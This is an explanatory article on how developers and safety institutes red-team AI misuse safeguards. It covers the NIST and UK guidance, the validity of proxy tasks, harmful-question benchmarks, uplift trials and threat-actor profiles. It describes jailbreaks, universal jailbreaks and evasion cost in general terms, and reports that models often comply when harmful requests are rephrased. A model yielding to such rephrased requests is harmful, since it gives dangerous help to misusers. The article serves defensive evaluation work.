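# How red teams test whether AI safeguards stop a well-resourced misuser

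## What a safeguard red-team test asks

Companies that develop advanced AI models try to stop people from using them to do serious harm. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, run a second model that screens inputs and outputs, check who their customers are, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Each of these measures is a *safeguard*. In a safeguard red-team test, a group of people called the *red team*, sometimes using software, tries to defeat the safeguards and reports how far it got.

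A safeguard red-team test should find out whether an adequately resourced red team can misuse the model to reach a predetermined goal, or complete a related proxy task, in a realistic deployment. This advice to developers is Practice 4.2 of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The institute had in mind help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual imagery of children or non-consenting adults.

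"Adequately resourced" means that the team's skill, money, time and access are comparable to those of the *threat actor*, the kind of adversary the team represents. A developer learns little about the threat from a state weapons programme if the testers are two amateurs working for an afternoon. The *predetermined goal* is the outcome that the developer has agreed, before the test starts, to count as successful misuse. Because nobody should build a weapon to see whether a model helps, teams often attempt a *proxy task*, a safer task from which the developer infers something about the real goal. The institute wanted proxies to be at least as easy as the real task. A realistic deployment is the product as customers use it, with its filters and tools in place.

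The rest of Practice 4.2 concerns how to give the red team a fair chance of winning. The institute advised developers to:

- choose people for their ability to succeed at the task, and look at their expertise, their independence from the developer and any incentive they might have to go easy;
- settle a measure of success in advance and reward the team for reaching it;
- tell the team at least as much about the system as an attacker could learn;
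- waive the terms of service and legal liability, since the team's work would otherwise break the rules that every customer accepts;
- try each level of access that a threat actor might have, from an ordinary programming interface up to the model's own code and parameters, and find the lowest level at which the team succeeds.

For each exercise, the developer should then record the relevant risk, the goal, who was on the team, what time, resources and access the team had, the result, and how the team interpreted it.

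A successful attack is stronger evidence about the safeguards than a failed one. If a team with less time and money than the threat actor reaches the goal, the safeguards are inadequate against that actor. If the team fails, the developer knows that these people did not find a way in the weeks they had, which is reassuring only to the extent that they matched the threat actor. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote that organisations may be unable to simulate a malicious actor's resources, time or niche expertise, and that few techniques exist for judging safeguards under real-world conditions.

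### Capability evaluations and refusal benchmarks

Developers also run two other kinds of test that people sometimes mistake for safeguard tests. Suppose a developer worries that a moderately skilled criminal gang could use its model to break into company networks.

In a *capability evaluation*, the developer's engineers switch off whatever would make the model refuse and see how far it gets in attacking a practice network sealed off from the internet. The U.S. AI Safety Institute told evaluators to get the model's best performance by adjusting the prompts, adding supporting software or training it further. In a *refusal benchmark*, the engineers submit a fixed list of, say, 500 requests for help with break-ins and calculate the share that the model declines. In a *safeguard red-team test*, the developer hires people with the gang's level of skill, gives them customer accounts and several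 weeks, and pays them if they take over the practice network with the model's help.

The three results can easily disagree. A model that declines 490 of the 500 requests may still fail the red-team test on the first day, because the testers, like criminals, choose their own questions and keep trying after a refusal. The institute pointed out that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply when an adversary rephrases them. A benchmark is easy to run and repeat, so it is useful for detecting that an update has weakened a safeguard, but it doesn't include an adversary who is actively trying to defeat that safeguard.

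If the practice network survives the red team, the safeguards may have held or the model may be bad at hacking, and a developer can't tell which from the red-team result alone. Testing the model without safeguards as well as with them, as suggested in Practice 4.2, helps separate the two explanations. Even a capable model may add little to what the gang could already do with other tools. A model's *uplift* is how much it increases an adversary's chance of success compared with those tools. The institute called the additional risk a model introduces "marginal risk" and wanted developers to measure risk against what adversaries could already do without the model.

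### Kinds of safeguard and kinds of jailbreak

The British counterpart of the American institute has sorted safeguards by the job they do. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, its safeguards team distinguished three kinds:

- *System safeguards* keep a person who already has access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Trained refusals belong here, and so do *classifiers*, separate models that read inputs or outputs and block those they judge harmful.
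- *Access safeguards* keep a threat actor from reaching the system at all. Identity checks and account bans are examples.
- *Maintenance safeguards* keep the other two kinds effective over time. A developer might, for instance, watch for newly published attacks and retrain its classifiers against them.

How a red team gets access determines which safeguards it tests. If the developer gives the team working accounts, the team skips the identity check, so a good result is no evidence that the check works.

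The scheme does not cover measures against theft of the model. The American institute made the same distinction between unauthorised access, which means breaking into a system, and unauthorised use, which means using legitimate access for a forbidden purpose. Its first example of unauthorised use was jailbreaking.

A *jailbreak* is an input or strategy that makes a safeguarded model give help it is meant to refuse. Inventing one can take specialised skill, but people without expertise can often use one once it has been published. Working jailbreaks against deployed models are generally widely available, according to joint comments to the American institute from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, and Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of data technologies. Safeguards that were sound at launch can therefore become weak even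 if the developer changes nothing.

A jailbreak is more useful to an adversary if it works on more requests. The gang in the example needs help with many steps, and if a jailbreak works for only one question, the gang has to start again for the next. A *universal jailbreak* works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. Researchers set different thresholds for "most", so a universal jailbreak in one study may not qualify in another. The *evasion cost* is the time or money an adversary must spend to get a given number of harmful requests answered. A safeguard that somebody can eventually beat may still protect the public if beating it takes more time or money than the threat actor has.

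### The UK institute's five steps

Practice 4.2 covers running the exercise. The British team focused more on what a developer does before and after it. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out the team's proposed five-step process in detail and comes with a template for developers to fill in.

1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve. A line in a usage policy such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so, ideally with the threat actors and assumptions spelled out.
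2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. It may keep commercially sensitive details from some of the parties involved.
3. It gathers evidence that they work. Red-teaming is one source, of all the safeguards together or of single components. Tests on existing datasets (the refusal benchmark is of this type) and automated attacks by other AI systems are others. Outsiders should either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
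4. It plans regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks keep appearing.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. The written justification resembles a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk is below a stated level.

Without the requirement stated in the first step, nobody could say whether 3 harmful answers in 200 hours of red teaming would be a pass or a failure. A developer that wrote its requirement after the test could fit it to the result. The UK AI Security Institute based the process on its own tests of deployed and unreleased models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and expected to revise it as the field changed.

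### From the first draft to the present

The American guidelines began with Executive Order 14110, in which the Biden administration directed NIST to write procedures for AI red-teaming. NIST first asked the public for information. In February 2024, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues complained in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that developers used "red-teaming" for several quite different activities. The term covered OpenAI's work with 50 outside experts, whom it paid about $100 an hour to spend 10 to 40 hours each looking for unwanted behaviour in its GPT-4 model. It also covered an event at a 2023 hacker convention, where about 2,200 members of the public had 50 minutes each to make various models misbehave.

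For catastrophic misuse, the group, who worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended something closer to the older cybersecurity meaning of red teaming, where trained specialists may spend weeks or months trying to compromise a system. In what they called "adversary simulation", skilled people imitate a well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated adversary pursuing one malicious goal. Because it is expensive, they would reserve it for threats to national security. Their example was an exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which 14 teams of three planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with the internet alone, and eight specialists assessed the plans. That design measures uplift, or how much the model helps an attacker, more directly than it measures safeguards. However, CDT and Data & Society cited the same RAND work as evidence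 that a team's success at jailbreaking largely decided whether it reached its goal.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) on 26 July, with comments due by 9 September, according to *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a notice by the law firm Akin Gump. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society responded to the draft.

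CDT and Data & Society, which commented most on red teams, wanted every team to include subject experts, among them people who study the social side of a harm (fraud by phishing as well as sophisticated intrusion, for example). They also wanted developers to teach teams the known ways around safeguards. Teams should work with the product's real filters and tools in place, they said, because the level of risk a test finds depends heavily on the setting in which the model is deployed. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* called for wider use of red teams before release and more attention to the outside tools a model can call on.

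*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, comments by Schuett, Williams and colleagues on the draft of the same title, focused on the decision that follows the tests. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) but wrote in their own names. In their view, developers should be able to use capability thresholds, which set the protections required at a given level of ability, and should not decide on release only by comparing a risk estimate with a risk threshold. They also thought the developers of the most capable models should prepare a safety case.

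The second draft followed on 15 January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes, including new appendices on biological, chemical and cyber risks and more guidance for open models. The list has no entry for red-teaming, but NIST had rewritten much of Practice 4.2.

| | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main recommendation | Verify that an adequately resourced red team is unable to misuse the model | Evaluate whether an adequately resourced red team can misuse the model |
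| Team members | Rely on external experts, meaningfully independent of the developer | Consider expertise, independence and diversity of perspectives |
| Lifetime of the result | State the period over which the result applies | Consider what may become public about beating the safeguards, and how quickly the developer could respond |
| What to test | Each level of access, in a realistic deployment | The same, and also the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a downstream product |

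Most of these changes loosened the advice, though the advice on what to test got stronger. Under the first draft, a developer could claim that a threat actor was unlikely to succeed only if a red team had tried and failed. Under the second, the developer runs the exercise to find out whether the actor is likely to succeed, and a separate practice covers the need for evidence before relying on a safeguard. The first draft recommended using external experts, while the second lists this as one consideration among several. The second draft also drops the stated period, which matters because jailbreaks spread quickly. The reassessment plan in the British process fills that gap better than the new wording does.

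The new draft includes some of what the commenters wanted. It mentions domain expertise and the downstream product, as CDT and Data & Society had asked. The institute also replaced a practice on setting an unacceptable level of risk with one on matching protections to capabilities, which is closer to GovAI's position. It did not add the advice to teach teams known jailbreaks to Practice 4.2, which covers this only through the general rule on information that was already there. It also did not add the phrase "adversary simulation", though both drafts compare the red team with a real threat actor.

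The institute took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, and no final version seems to exist. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A year later, NIST's news list for the center included two later documents in the series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, but no final text of AI 800-1. The body has since changed its name again, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its mandate still includes voluntary guidelines and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks but does not mention AI 800-1.

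## Choosing the goal and the proxy task

A developer bases the goal of a red-team test on its account of the threat. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to write a *threat profile* for each kind of misuse they are worried about, before they train the model. The profile covers the threat actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the help the model could give with each task, and the harm itself. Models often help with only some of the tasks. Someone who wants to release a toxin needs materials, a place to work and a way to spread it, and a chatbot can at most give advice about those. The red team's goal should therefore come from the part of the chain where the model's help could determine whether the actor succeeds.

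Red teams often can't attempt that part for real. The institute's examples of tests that would be too dangerous or unethical were developing a volatile substance, generating intimate images of people without their consent, and harming real people. Testers are also bound by the regulations and treaties that govern laboratory work on chemical and biological agents. The developer may not even have the knowledge needed to set the goal, because governments closely guard some information about these weapons and nobody at the developer may have access to it. The developer therefore looks for a proxy task, and has to justify drawing conclusions about the real task from a team's performance on the proxy.

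### When a proxy is valid

Under the institute's Practice 4.2, a proxy must be at least as easy as the real goal. This rule covers both the complexity of the task itself and any difficulty the safeguards add.

The rule exists because a team that fails at the easier of two tasks would presumably have failed at the harder one too. Failure on an easy proxy is therefore evidence that the team would also have failed at the real goal. Success proves only that the team got past the safeguards on the proxy. The real goal could have required more time or skill than the team had, so the developer still has to work out whether the team could have achieved it.

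The criminal gang from the previous section wants to break into company networks. Suppose a red team with the gang's skills would need 100 hours to get past the model's safeguards, then 40 hours of work with the model to take over a typical company's network. The developer can choose between two practice networks. Proxy A is slightly simpler than a real company's network, and the safeguards block requests about it slightly less often. Proxy B is much simpler, but it runs software on which the developer has trained its classifiers heavily, so evading them takes far longer.

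| Task | Work (hours) | Evasion (hours) | Total | Team with 130 hours | Team with 150 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real goal | 40 | 100 | 140 | Fails | Succeeds |
| Proxy A | 30 | 90 | 120 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Proxy B | 20 | 150 | 170 | Fails | Fails |

Proxy A is valid, because a team that runs out of time on its 120-hour task would also have run out of time on the real 140-hour one. Proxy B is invalid, although the work takes only half as long as the real job. A team that gives up on B after 150 hours could have reached the real goal in 140, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the safeguards had stopped the gang.

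A valid proxy can still make safeguards look weaker than they are. With 130 hours, the team would complete Proxy A but fall ten hours short of the real goal, so the developer might strengthen safeguards that were already adequate against an actor with that much time. That mistake costs money and may inconvenience honest customers, whereas the mistake with Proxy B leaves the gang with a working tool.

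A classifier that the developer has tuned to one topic can make the proxy task easier or harder than the real one. Suppose it has learned to block questions about a short list of dangerous pathogens, and the red team works on a harmless virus instead. The classifier may let every request through, so the team succeeds quickly without having to evade it. The developer then learns something about the model's knowledge of virology but almost nothing about its safeguards. If the developer has instead trained the classifier on the proxy's topic, perhaps because earlier red teams used the same proxy, the classifier blocks the proxy requests more reliably than the real ones. The team fails, and the safeguards look better than they are.

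In practice, developers don't have figures as neat as those in the table, because the test that measures the evasion cost comes after they choose the proxy. They can estimate it roughly by running the classifiers alone on proxy requests and dangerous ones and comparing how often they block each kind, since a classifier can judge a dangerous request without anyone answering it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer could also justify a lower-risk proxy by showing that it trains its safeguards to refuse the proxy as thoroughly as the real route to harm. Under the institute's rule, that training must be neither more nor less thorough for the proxy.

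Developers may also want to make the task easier if the red team is weaker than the threat actor. The institute suggested giving the team extra access to the model or dividing a complex task into pieces.

### Five relations between the test and the misuse

How much a developer can infer from a proxy task depends on how it relates to the real task. The institute distinguished five such relations in Appendix C of its draft.

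| Relation to the misuse | Example | What the developer may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system | Success and failure both apply directly |
| Safe proxy | Making a harmless biological agent with properties similar to a dangerous one's | Nearly the same, if the safe version demands the same capabilities |
| Subtask | Novices use the model to carry out one especially hard step of a laboratory procedure | Failure is strong evidence against success at the whole; success covers that step alone |
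| Similar capabilities | Studying how people use the model in ordinary biology laboratories | As much as the similarity allows; a distant task supports only a rough bound |
| Simpler task | Finding security flaws in short snippets of code | Failure suggests that the model poses no significant risk; success says little |

Proxy tasks that closely match the real goal are easiest to arrange in cybersecurity, since a company can consent to an attack on its own systems. No such consent is possible for an epidemic, so for chemical and biological risks the institute expected testers to use safe proxies where they could, and otherwise critical subtasks or tasks that require similar capabilities.

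A subtask works as a test only if the threat actor can't avoid it. Suppose a procedure has five steps and the red team never manages the third with the model's help. That is good evidence that a real actor couldn't complete the procedure either, unless they could buy the product of the third step or pay someone to carry it out. Choosing a subtask therefore requires knowing how the harm comes about, as well as what is convenient to test.

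Simpler tasks are informative when the model fails, but by January 2025 the best models had stopped failing at many of them. The institute noted that these models often matched human experts on the simpler chemical and biological tasks, so the tests could rule out little. It made an exception for tasks such as designing an agent or testing one by computer simulation.

The institute recommended that developers who draw an inference from a comparable task have scientific and national-security experts confirm the connection, write down their assumptions, and use several such tasks instead of one. In 2024, CDT and Data & Society had similarly asked developers to state clearly how uncertain their conclusions from proxy assessments are. The second draft includes an analysis of uncertainties among the records to keep for capability evaluations, but not among those for red-team exercises.

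The institute wrote Appendix C for capability evaluations. Its five relations compare the skills that two tasks require but not how safeguards react to the tasks, which is a problem when a developer applies the appendix to safeguards. For example, making a harmless virus may require the same laboratory skills as making a dangerous one, so it would qualify as a safe proxy under the appendix. But it is a poor test of the classifiers if they treat the two tasks differently. A developer therefore has to compare both the skills the tasks require and how hard it is to evade the safeguards on each.

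### Sets of harmful questions

The most common proxy is a list of questions that a malicious user might ask. The red team succeeds to the extent that it gets the safeguarded model to answer them. The questions are subtasks in the sense of Appendix C, since an actor who depends on the model must get answers before using them. Question sets are much cheaper than laboratory work, and a developer can reuse them on its next model.

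#### Who writes the questions

Specialists in the threat write the test prompts. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, fifteen experts with doctorates in virology, microbiology, biosecurity and related fields wrote 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and was included only if the reviewers reached consensus. The group varied the prompts' length, tone and framing so that a model could not do well merely by reacting to alarming words.

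The set has three tiers. A model should refuse to answer 249 of the prompts for nearly everyone, because they concern the narrow range of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe. Another 149 concern research with legitimate uses and notable potential for misuse, which a model might discuss with verified scientists but should refuse to discuss with the general public. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some are borderline, and a model should answer them all. Without that last group, a model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score.

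*BioTIER* is a refusal benchmark, but a red team can use the same kind of list differently. In the exercise Clymer and colleagues described, each entry stands for a piece of information that the testers try to get. They may word their requests however they like and hold as many conversations as they need.

#### How developers argue that the set is broad enough

Because no list can contain every question a threat actor might ask, Clymer and colleagues proposed a *covering subset*, with questions on every stage of the path to harm, in the proportions in which a malicious user would ask them. Experts can estimate those proportions, and so can researchers who have watched people attempt similar work with a model's help. Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio took a more mechanical approach, checking their finished set of prompts against their list of themes and types of biological agent, then commissioning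 new prompts where they found gaps.

The breakdown of results matters as much as the breadth of the question set. Imagine 100 questions, ten on each of ten stages, of which the safeguards block 90. If the ten answered questions are scattered across the stages, an adversary has only fragments, but if all ten belong to the one stage the adversary couldn't manage alone, the safeguards have failed where they were needed, and the overall 90% doesn't show this. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks by category of biological risk, together with how often the safeguards wrongly block harmless prompts. According to GovAI, there is currently no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them across companies.

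Outsiders can rarely check a developer's claim of coverage, because the questions themselves may be hazardous. A list of the right things to ask gives some help to a person who doesn't know where to begin. The U.S. AI Safety Institute thought that detailed threat scenarios and information about specific pathogens might be suitable only for a limited group. Clymer and colleagues would also keep the questions from the developer's own safeguards team, so that it doesn't tune the classifiers to the test. This guards against the error in Proxy B, where the safeguards were stronger on the test than on the real task.

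#### How graders score the answers

A model can reply without refusing and still provide little help, so counting the replies isn't enough. In Clymer and colleagues' design, the tester picks out the useful parts of the model's output and submits them for a grade between 0 and 1, where 0 means no help and 1 means the answer is as helpful as the one from the *pre-mitigation* model, a version of the same model without safeguards that the developer has trained to answer every request.

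Comparing the red team's answer with the unsafeguarded model's answer isolates the effect of the safeguards. If the unsafeguarded model's answer scores 6 out of 10 on an expert's scale and the red team's scores 3, the grade is about 0.5, and the safeguards have removed roughly half of the help. A grade of 1 means that they removed none of it, but the answer may still be poor, because a model that knows little about the question will answer it poorly with or without safeguards. The developer needs a separate capability evaluation to know how much an answer with a grade of 1 would help an adversary.

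The developer must also decide whether testers may know the correct answers. The most realistic arrangement is to withhold them and penalise wrong submissions heavily, since a real attacker who relied on false information would lose time. This doesn't work when testers have seen a question in an earlier round, or when the question is a harmless substitute whose answer is on the internet. The developer can instead give out the answers in advance, but testers can then see at once where the model has gone wrong, which makes their task easier than an attacker's. In their main example, Clymer and colleagues use a compromise that an Anthropic bounty also used, in which testers don't know the answers but may submit without penalty, at most once every five minutes.

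Testers in this design can also attempt the questions in any order, starting with the easiest. This gives the red team another advantage over a real actor, who needs particular answers at particular times. A developer could reduce this advantage by scoring testers on their worst category, so that someone who obtained nine answers about one stage and one about another would score one. Clymer and colleagues considered this scoring less generous than a free choice of questions, but still more generous than real conditions.

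#### Conservative representative harms

For some risks, even a covering subset is impractical. Malicious software can do damage in so many ways that no expert could list the stages of each. For such cases, Clymer and colleagues advise picking *representative harms* that are conservative, meaning tasks that are particularly easy or particularly close to innocent uses. The developer should choose tasks such that users who can't get the model's help with them probably can't get its help with anything else in the category, and should support that claim with data or expert judgement.

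Both criteria fit the institute's rule. An easy task reduces the hours of work, and one that resembles ordinary programming also reduces the hours spent on evasion, because classifiers find it hard to block without blocking honest programmers. That resemblance can make the test too severe. A red team will often succeed at a nearly innocent task, and the developer may then tighten its safeguards in ways that hinder legitimate users, to prevent something barely harmful. Clymer and colleagues acknowledged that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf".

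### From answers to outcomes

A set of harmful questions doesn't measure what people can do with the answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in the largest public randomised trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks of four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

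All participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, so they had to work out the methods and request materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Assessors didn't know which group a sample came from. The trial was itself a proxy made up of subtasks. Participants grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA and produced a harmless virus carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how useful a model's help is to an adversary who obtains it.

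The preregistered main outcome was completion of those three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Because so few people finished, the trial was unlikely to settle whether models help. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

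Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers divided the four tasks after the introductory pipetting exercise into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the group with models got that far. In an unplanned analysis pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models raise success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, but makes a very large average effect unlikely for these models and users.

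Hong and colleagues chose models that scored high on biology benchmarks, so the results show a wide gap between answering questions and helping a novice in the laboratory. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and wrong reagents for the cloning task, and novices may not know enough to notice. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture than people who used them less. Getting a list of harmful questions answered is therefore considerably easier than producing the harm. This satisfies the validity rule, which requires a proxy to be easier than the harm, but it also makes a red team's success weaker evidence about what novices could do than it might appear. The success could be stronger evidence about experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

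Much of the institute's scheme depends on experts' estimates of difficulty, and the trial suggests that these can be far off. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of estimates were far too high. But cell culture, which was thought to require hands-on teaching, turned out easier than expected. If specialists can misjudge the difficulty of harmless laboratory tasks by this much, a developer should leave a wide margin for error when it judges a proxy to be easier than a task nobody may attempt.

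These results apply to models from mid-2025. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. Developers have since released much more capable models, and users have had more practice with them. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and a developer can't cite it as evidence that a 2026 model provides little additional help.

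### Validating a proxy by measurement

If expert judgement is unreliable, developers could try to measure how well one task predicts another. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to do this in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They measure uplift by dividing people's performance with a model by their performance without it, so 1 means no benefit. They objected that red-team exercises usually end as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could act on it.

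Their review of earlier uplift studies shows how much such figures vary. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was 2.1 in one study in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a bioweapon, and 1.5 in a later study whose task was described the same way. In a study about reconstructing a virus, it was 1.32. The participants and scoring may have differed as well as the tasks, but a developer that ran only one of these studies could have formed quite a different impression depending on which one it ran.

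Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring every task on a fixed list of features. Their example list has 18, including complexity, required expertise, knowledge of chemistry or programming, tools, and how reversible the consequences are. A formula uses the scores to calculate how similar two tasks are. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to find how similar two tasks must be for results on one to predict results on the other. A proxy would have to predict results on similar tasks before anyone used it to predict results on less similar ones.

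Vaccaro and colleagues illustrated the method with a proxy task in which someone designs a procedure for making a benign protein from mail-order materials. The real task is to plan how to acquire materials that could serve a weapon. The similarity between the two tasks is 0.78, which their formula converts into an 88% probability that the proxy is valid. These numbers only illustrate the calculation, because the group assumed the values behind them. Under the same assumptions, two tasks with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of counting as a valid pair. The group said that the features, weights and thresholds all need testing against real data.

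The proposed standard of validity also needs settling, because the main text and the appendix give different minimums. The main text suggests that a proxy should explain at least 25% of the variation in results on the other task. The appendix sets the minimum at a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to only about 6% of the variation. Meeting only the lower standard would be very weak support for a decision about releasing a model.

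Even a high correlation would not be enough for safeguard tests. Suppose a developer had ten pairs of tasks, and in each pair the proxy took exactly 30 hours longer than the real task. The correlation would be perfect, but every proxy would break the institute's rule, because a team could run out of time on the proxy when it had enough for the real goal. The method also measures how much a model's help is worth but leaves out the hours a team spends on evasion, and those hours made Proxy B invalid in the earlier example. Researchers can measure both tasks in a pair only when both are safe, so for the most dangerous goals, someone must still argue that a relation found among harmless tasks also holds.

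## Matching the red team to the adversary

In the previous section's example, the gang needed 140 hours to reach its goal. If the gang has 150 hours and the red team only 130, the team fails, and the developer wrongly concludes that the safeguards would stop the gang. The same mistake can happen if the team has less skill, money, information or legal freedom than the gang. The developer therefore has to describe the threat actor before choosing a team.

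### Threat-actor profiles

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) listed questions that a description of the adversary should answer. These include how many malicious users there are, what they want and why, how much computing power they have, whether they know which model they are dealing with, and whether they can query it repeatedly to look for weaknesses. The group, at the AI data company Scale AI, thought red-teaming research should give more priority to what real attackers might do.

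Appendix D of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft included some profiles for chemical and biological weapons. It separated states from non-state actors and gave three examples of kinds of non-state actor. Clymer and colleagues built their safety case around a single kind of actor, the *novice* or "lone wolf". The last column of the table is an inference from each description.

| Threat actor | Description | What a matching red team needs |
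|---|---|---|
| Novice (Clymer and colleagues) | One person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 | Skill at defeating safeguards and a small budget |
| Lone actor or small group (the institute) | Malicious intent, limited expertise and resources | Much the same |
| Individual scientist (the institute) | A doctorate or equivalent experience in a relevant branch of biology | The same skill, and a specialist who can build on a partial answer |
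| Organised violent group (the institute) | Several members, some funding, possible access to relevant facilities | Several people working together for a long time with a larger budget |
| State (the institute) | Multiple expert scientists, extensive resources, specialised facilities | More than most developers can assemble without a government's help |

The institute suggested assessing each actor on four dimensions: scientific expertise, time, the ability to acquire materials and facilities, and the ability to use AI models. Scientific expertise includes practical laboratory knowledge and having people to ask for help. The ability to use AI models includes getting past safeguards, building software around a model, and stealing a model. Clymer and colleagues' profile has fewer dimensions, but its dollar figure makes it easier to check whether a red team had enough money.

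The choice of actor limits what a developer can claim from a test. Suppose five skilled testers with no training in biology spend three months and $20,000 on a model and obtain almost nothing useful. That is decent evidence about a novice, though the developer would have to explain why another $10,000 wouldn't have helped. It is weaker evidence about a scientist, who could ask narrower questions and make use of an incomplete answer, and almost no evidence about a state.

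A developer could exploit this by choosing a weak actor and passing an easy test. Clymer and colleagues' safety case therefore includes a separate claim that the model can raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one path to harm. Experts would have to support that claim with the results of capability evaluations. If the model also gives substantial help to trained scientists, the claim is false, and the argument fails even if no novice could defeat the safeguards.

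One capability may require several adversary profiles. The institute pointed out that a criminal organisation and a state might make different use of the same ability to find software flaws. It recommended grouping cyber attackers by motive and sophistication, for instance by whether they develop their own tools or use ready-made ones. It also thought government agencies could supply profiles for chemical and biological threats, since they know more about real adversaries than developers do.

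### The comparison, dimension by dimension

With a profile written down, the developer can put the red team beside the actor. The figures below are invented for the criminal gang.

| Dimension | Gang | Red team | Who has more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expertise | Two experienced intruders | Three professional security testers | Team |
| Skill at defeating safeguards | Uses jailbreaks that others have published | Includes one specialist | Team |
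| Time | Six months | Six weeks | Gang |
| Money | $50,000 | $10,000 | Gang |
| Information about the safeguards | Public documents and trial and error | A full description from the developer | Team |
| Legal freedom | Ignores the law | Free of the developer's terms, but not of the law | Gang |

The team is ahead on three rows and behind on three, but that doesn't make it an even match. Nobody has established how many weeks of searching a full description of the safeguards saves. If the only jailbreak takes four months to find, an extra security tester won't help much. The developer has to check separately whether each shortfall could explain the team's failure.

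The first two rows are separate because different people often have the two skills. A virologist can tell whether an answer is useful but may not know how to get it from a model that refuses, while a jailbreak specialist may get the answer without understanding it. Clymer and colleagues could hire contractors for their record at defeating safeguards because testers in this design learn from the grading how good each answer is. A team that has to use the answers to carry out a task needs both kinds of people.

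A red team's total hours can be misleading because they don't show how long each person worked. According to the figures Ee and colleagues collected, OpenAI's 50 experts spent between 500 and 2,000 hours on GPT-4 altogether, and none of them worked for more than 40 hours. The 2,200 people at the 2023 hacker convention spent about 1,800 hours altogether, but had only 50 minutes each. In Clymer and colleagues' model, a novice counts as making an attempt only after spending more than two weeks on it. A red team representing that novice needs at least some people who work for that long.

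Money matters partly because it can buy other resources, including skill. At the $100 an hour that OpenAI paid its experts, a novice with $30,000 could hire a specialist for 300 hours instead of relying only on their own skills. Clymer and colleagues therefore let testers use whatever the actor could use, including social media, research papers, black markets, online workers and a cash budget.

### Closing the gaps

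When the red team falls short of the adversary, the institute advised in Practice 4.2 giving it other resources or making its task easier. How to do this depends on what the team lacks.

*Extra access* can make up for a red team's limited time. The developer might tell the team which safeguard blocked a request, which an outsider would have to work out slowly. The institute supported its advice by citing a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access means testing a model only through its inputs and outputs. If a team fails even with extra access, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work. If the team succeeds, the developer still has to find out whether a user without that access could have done the same.

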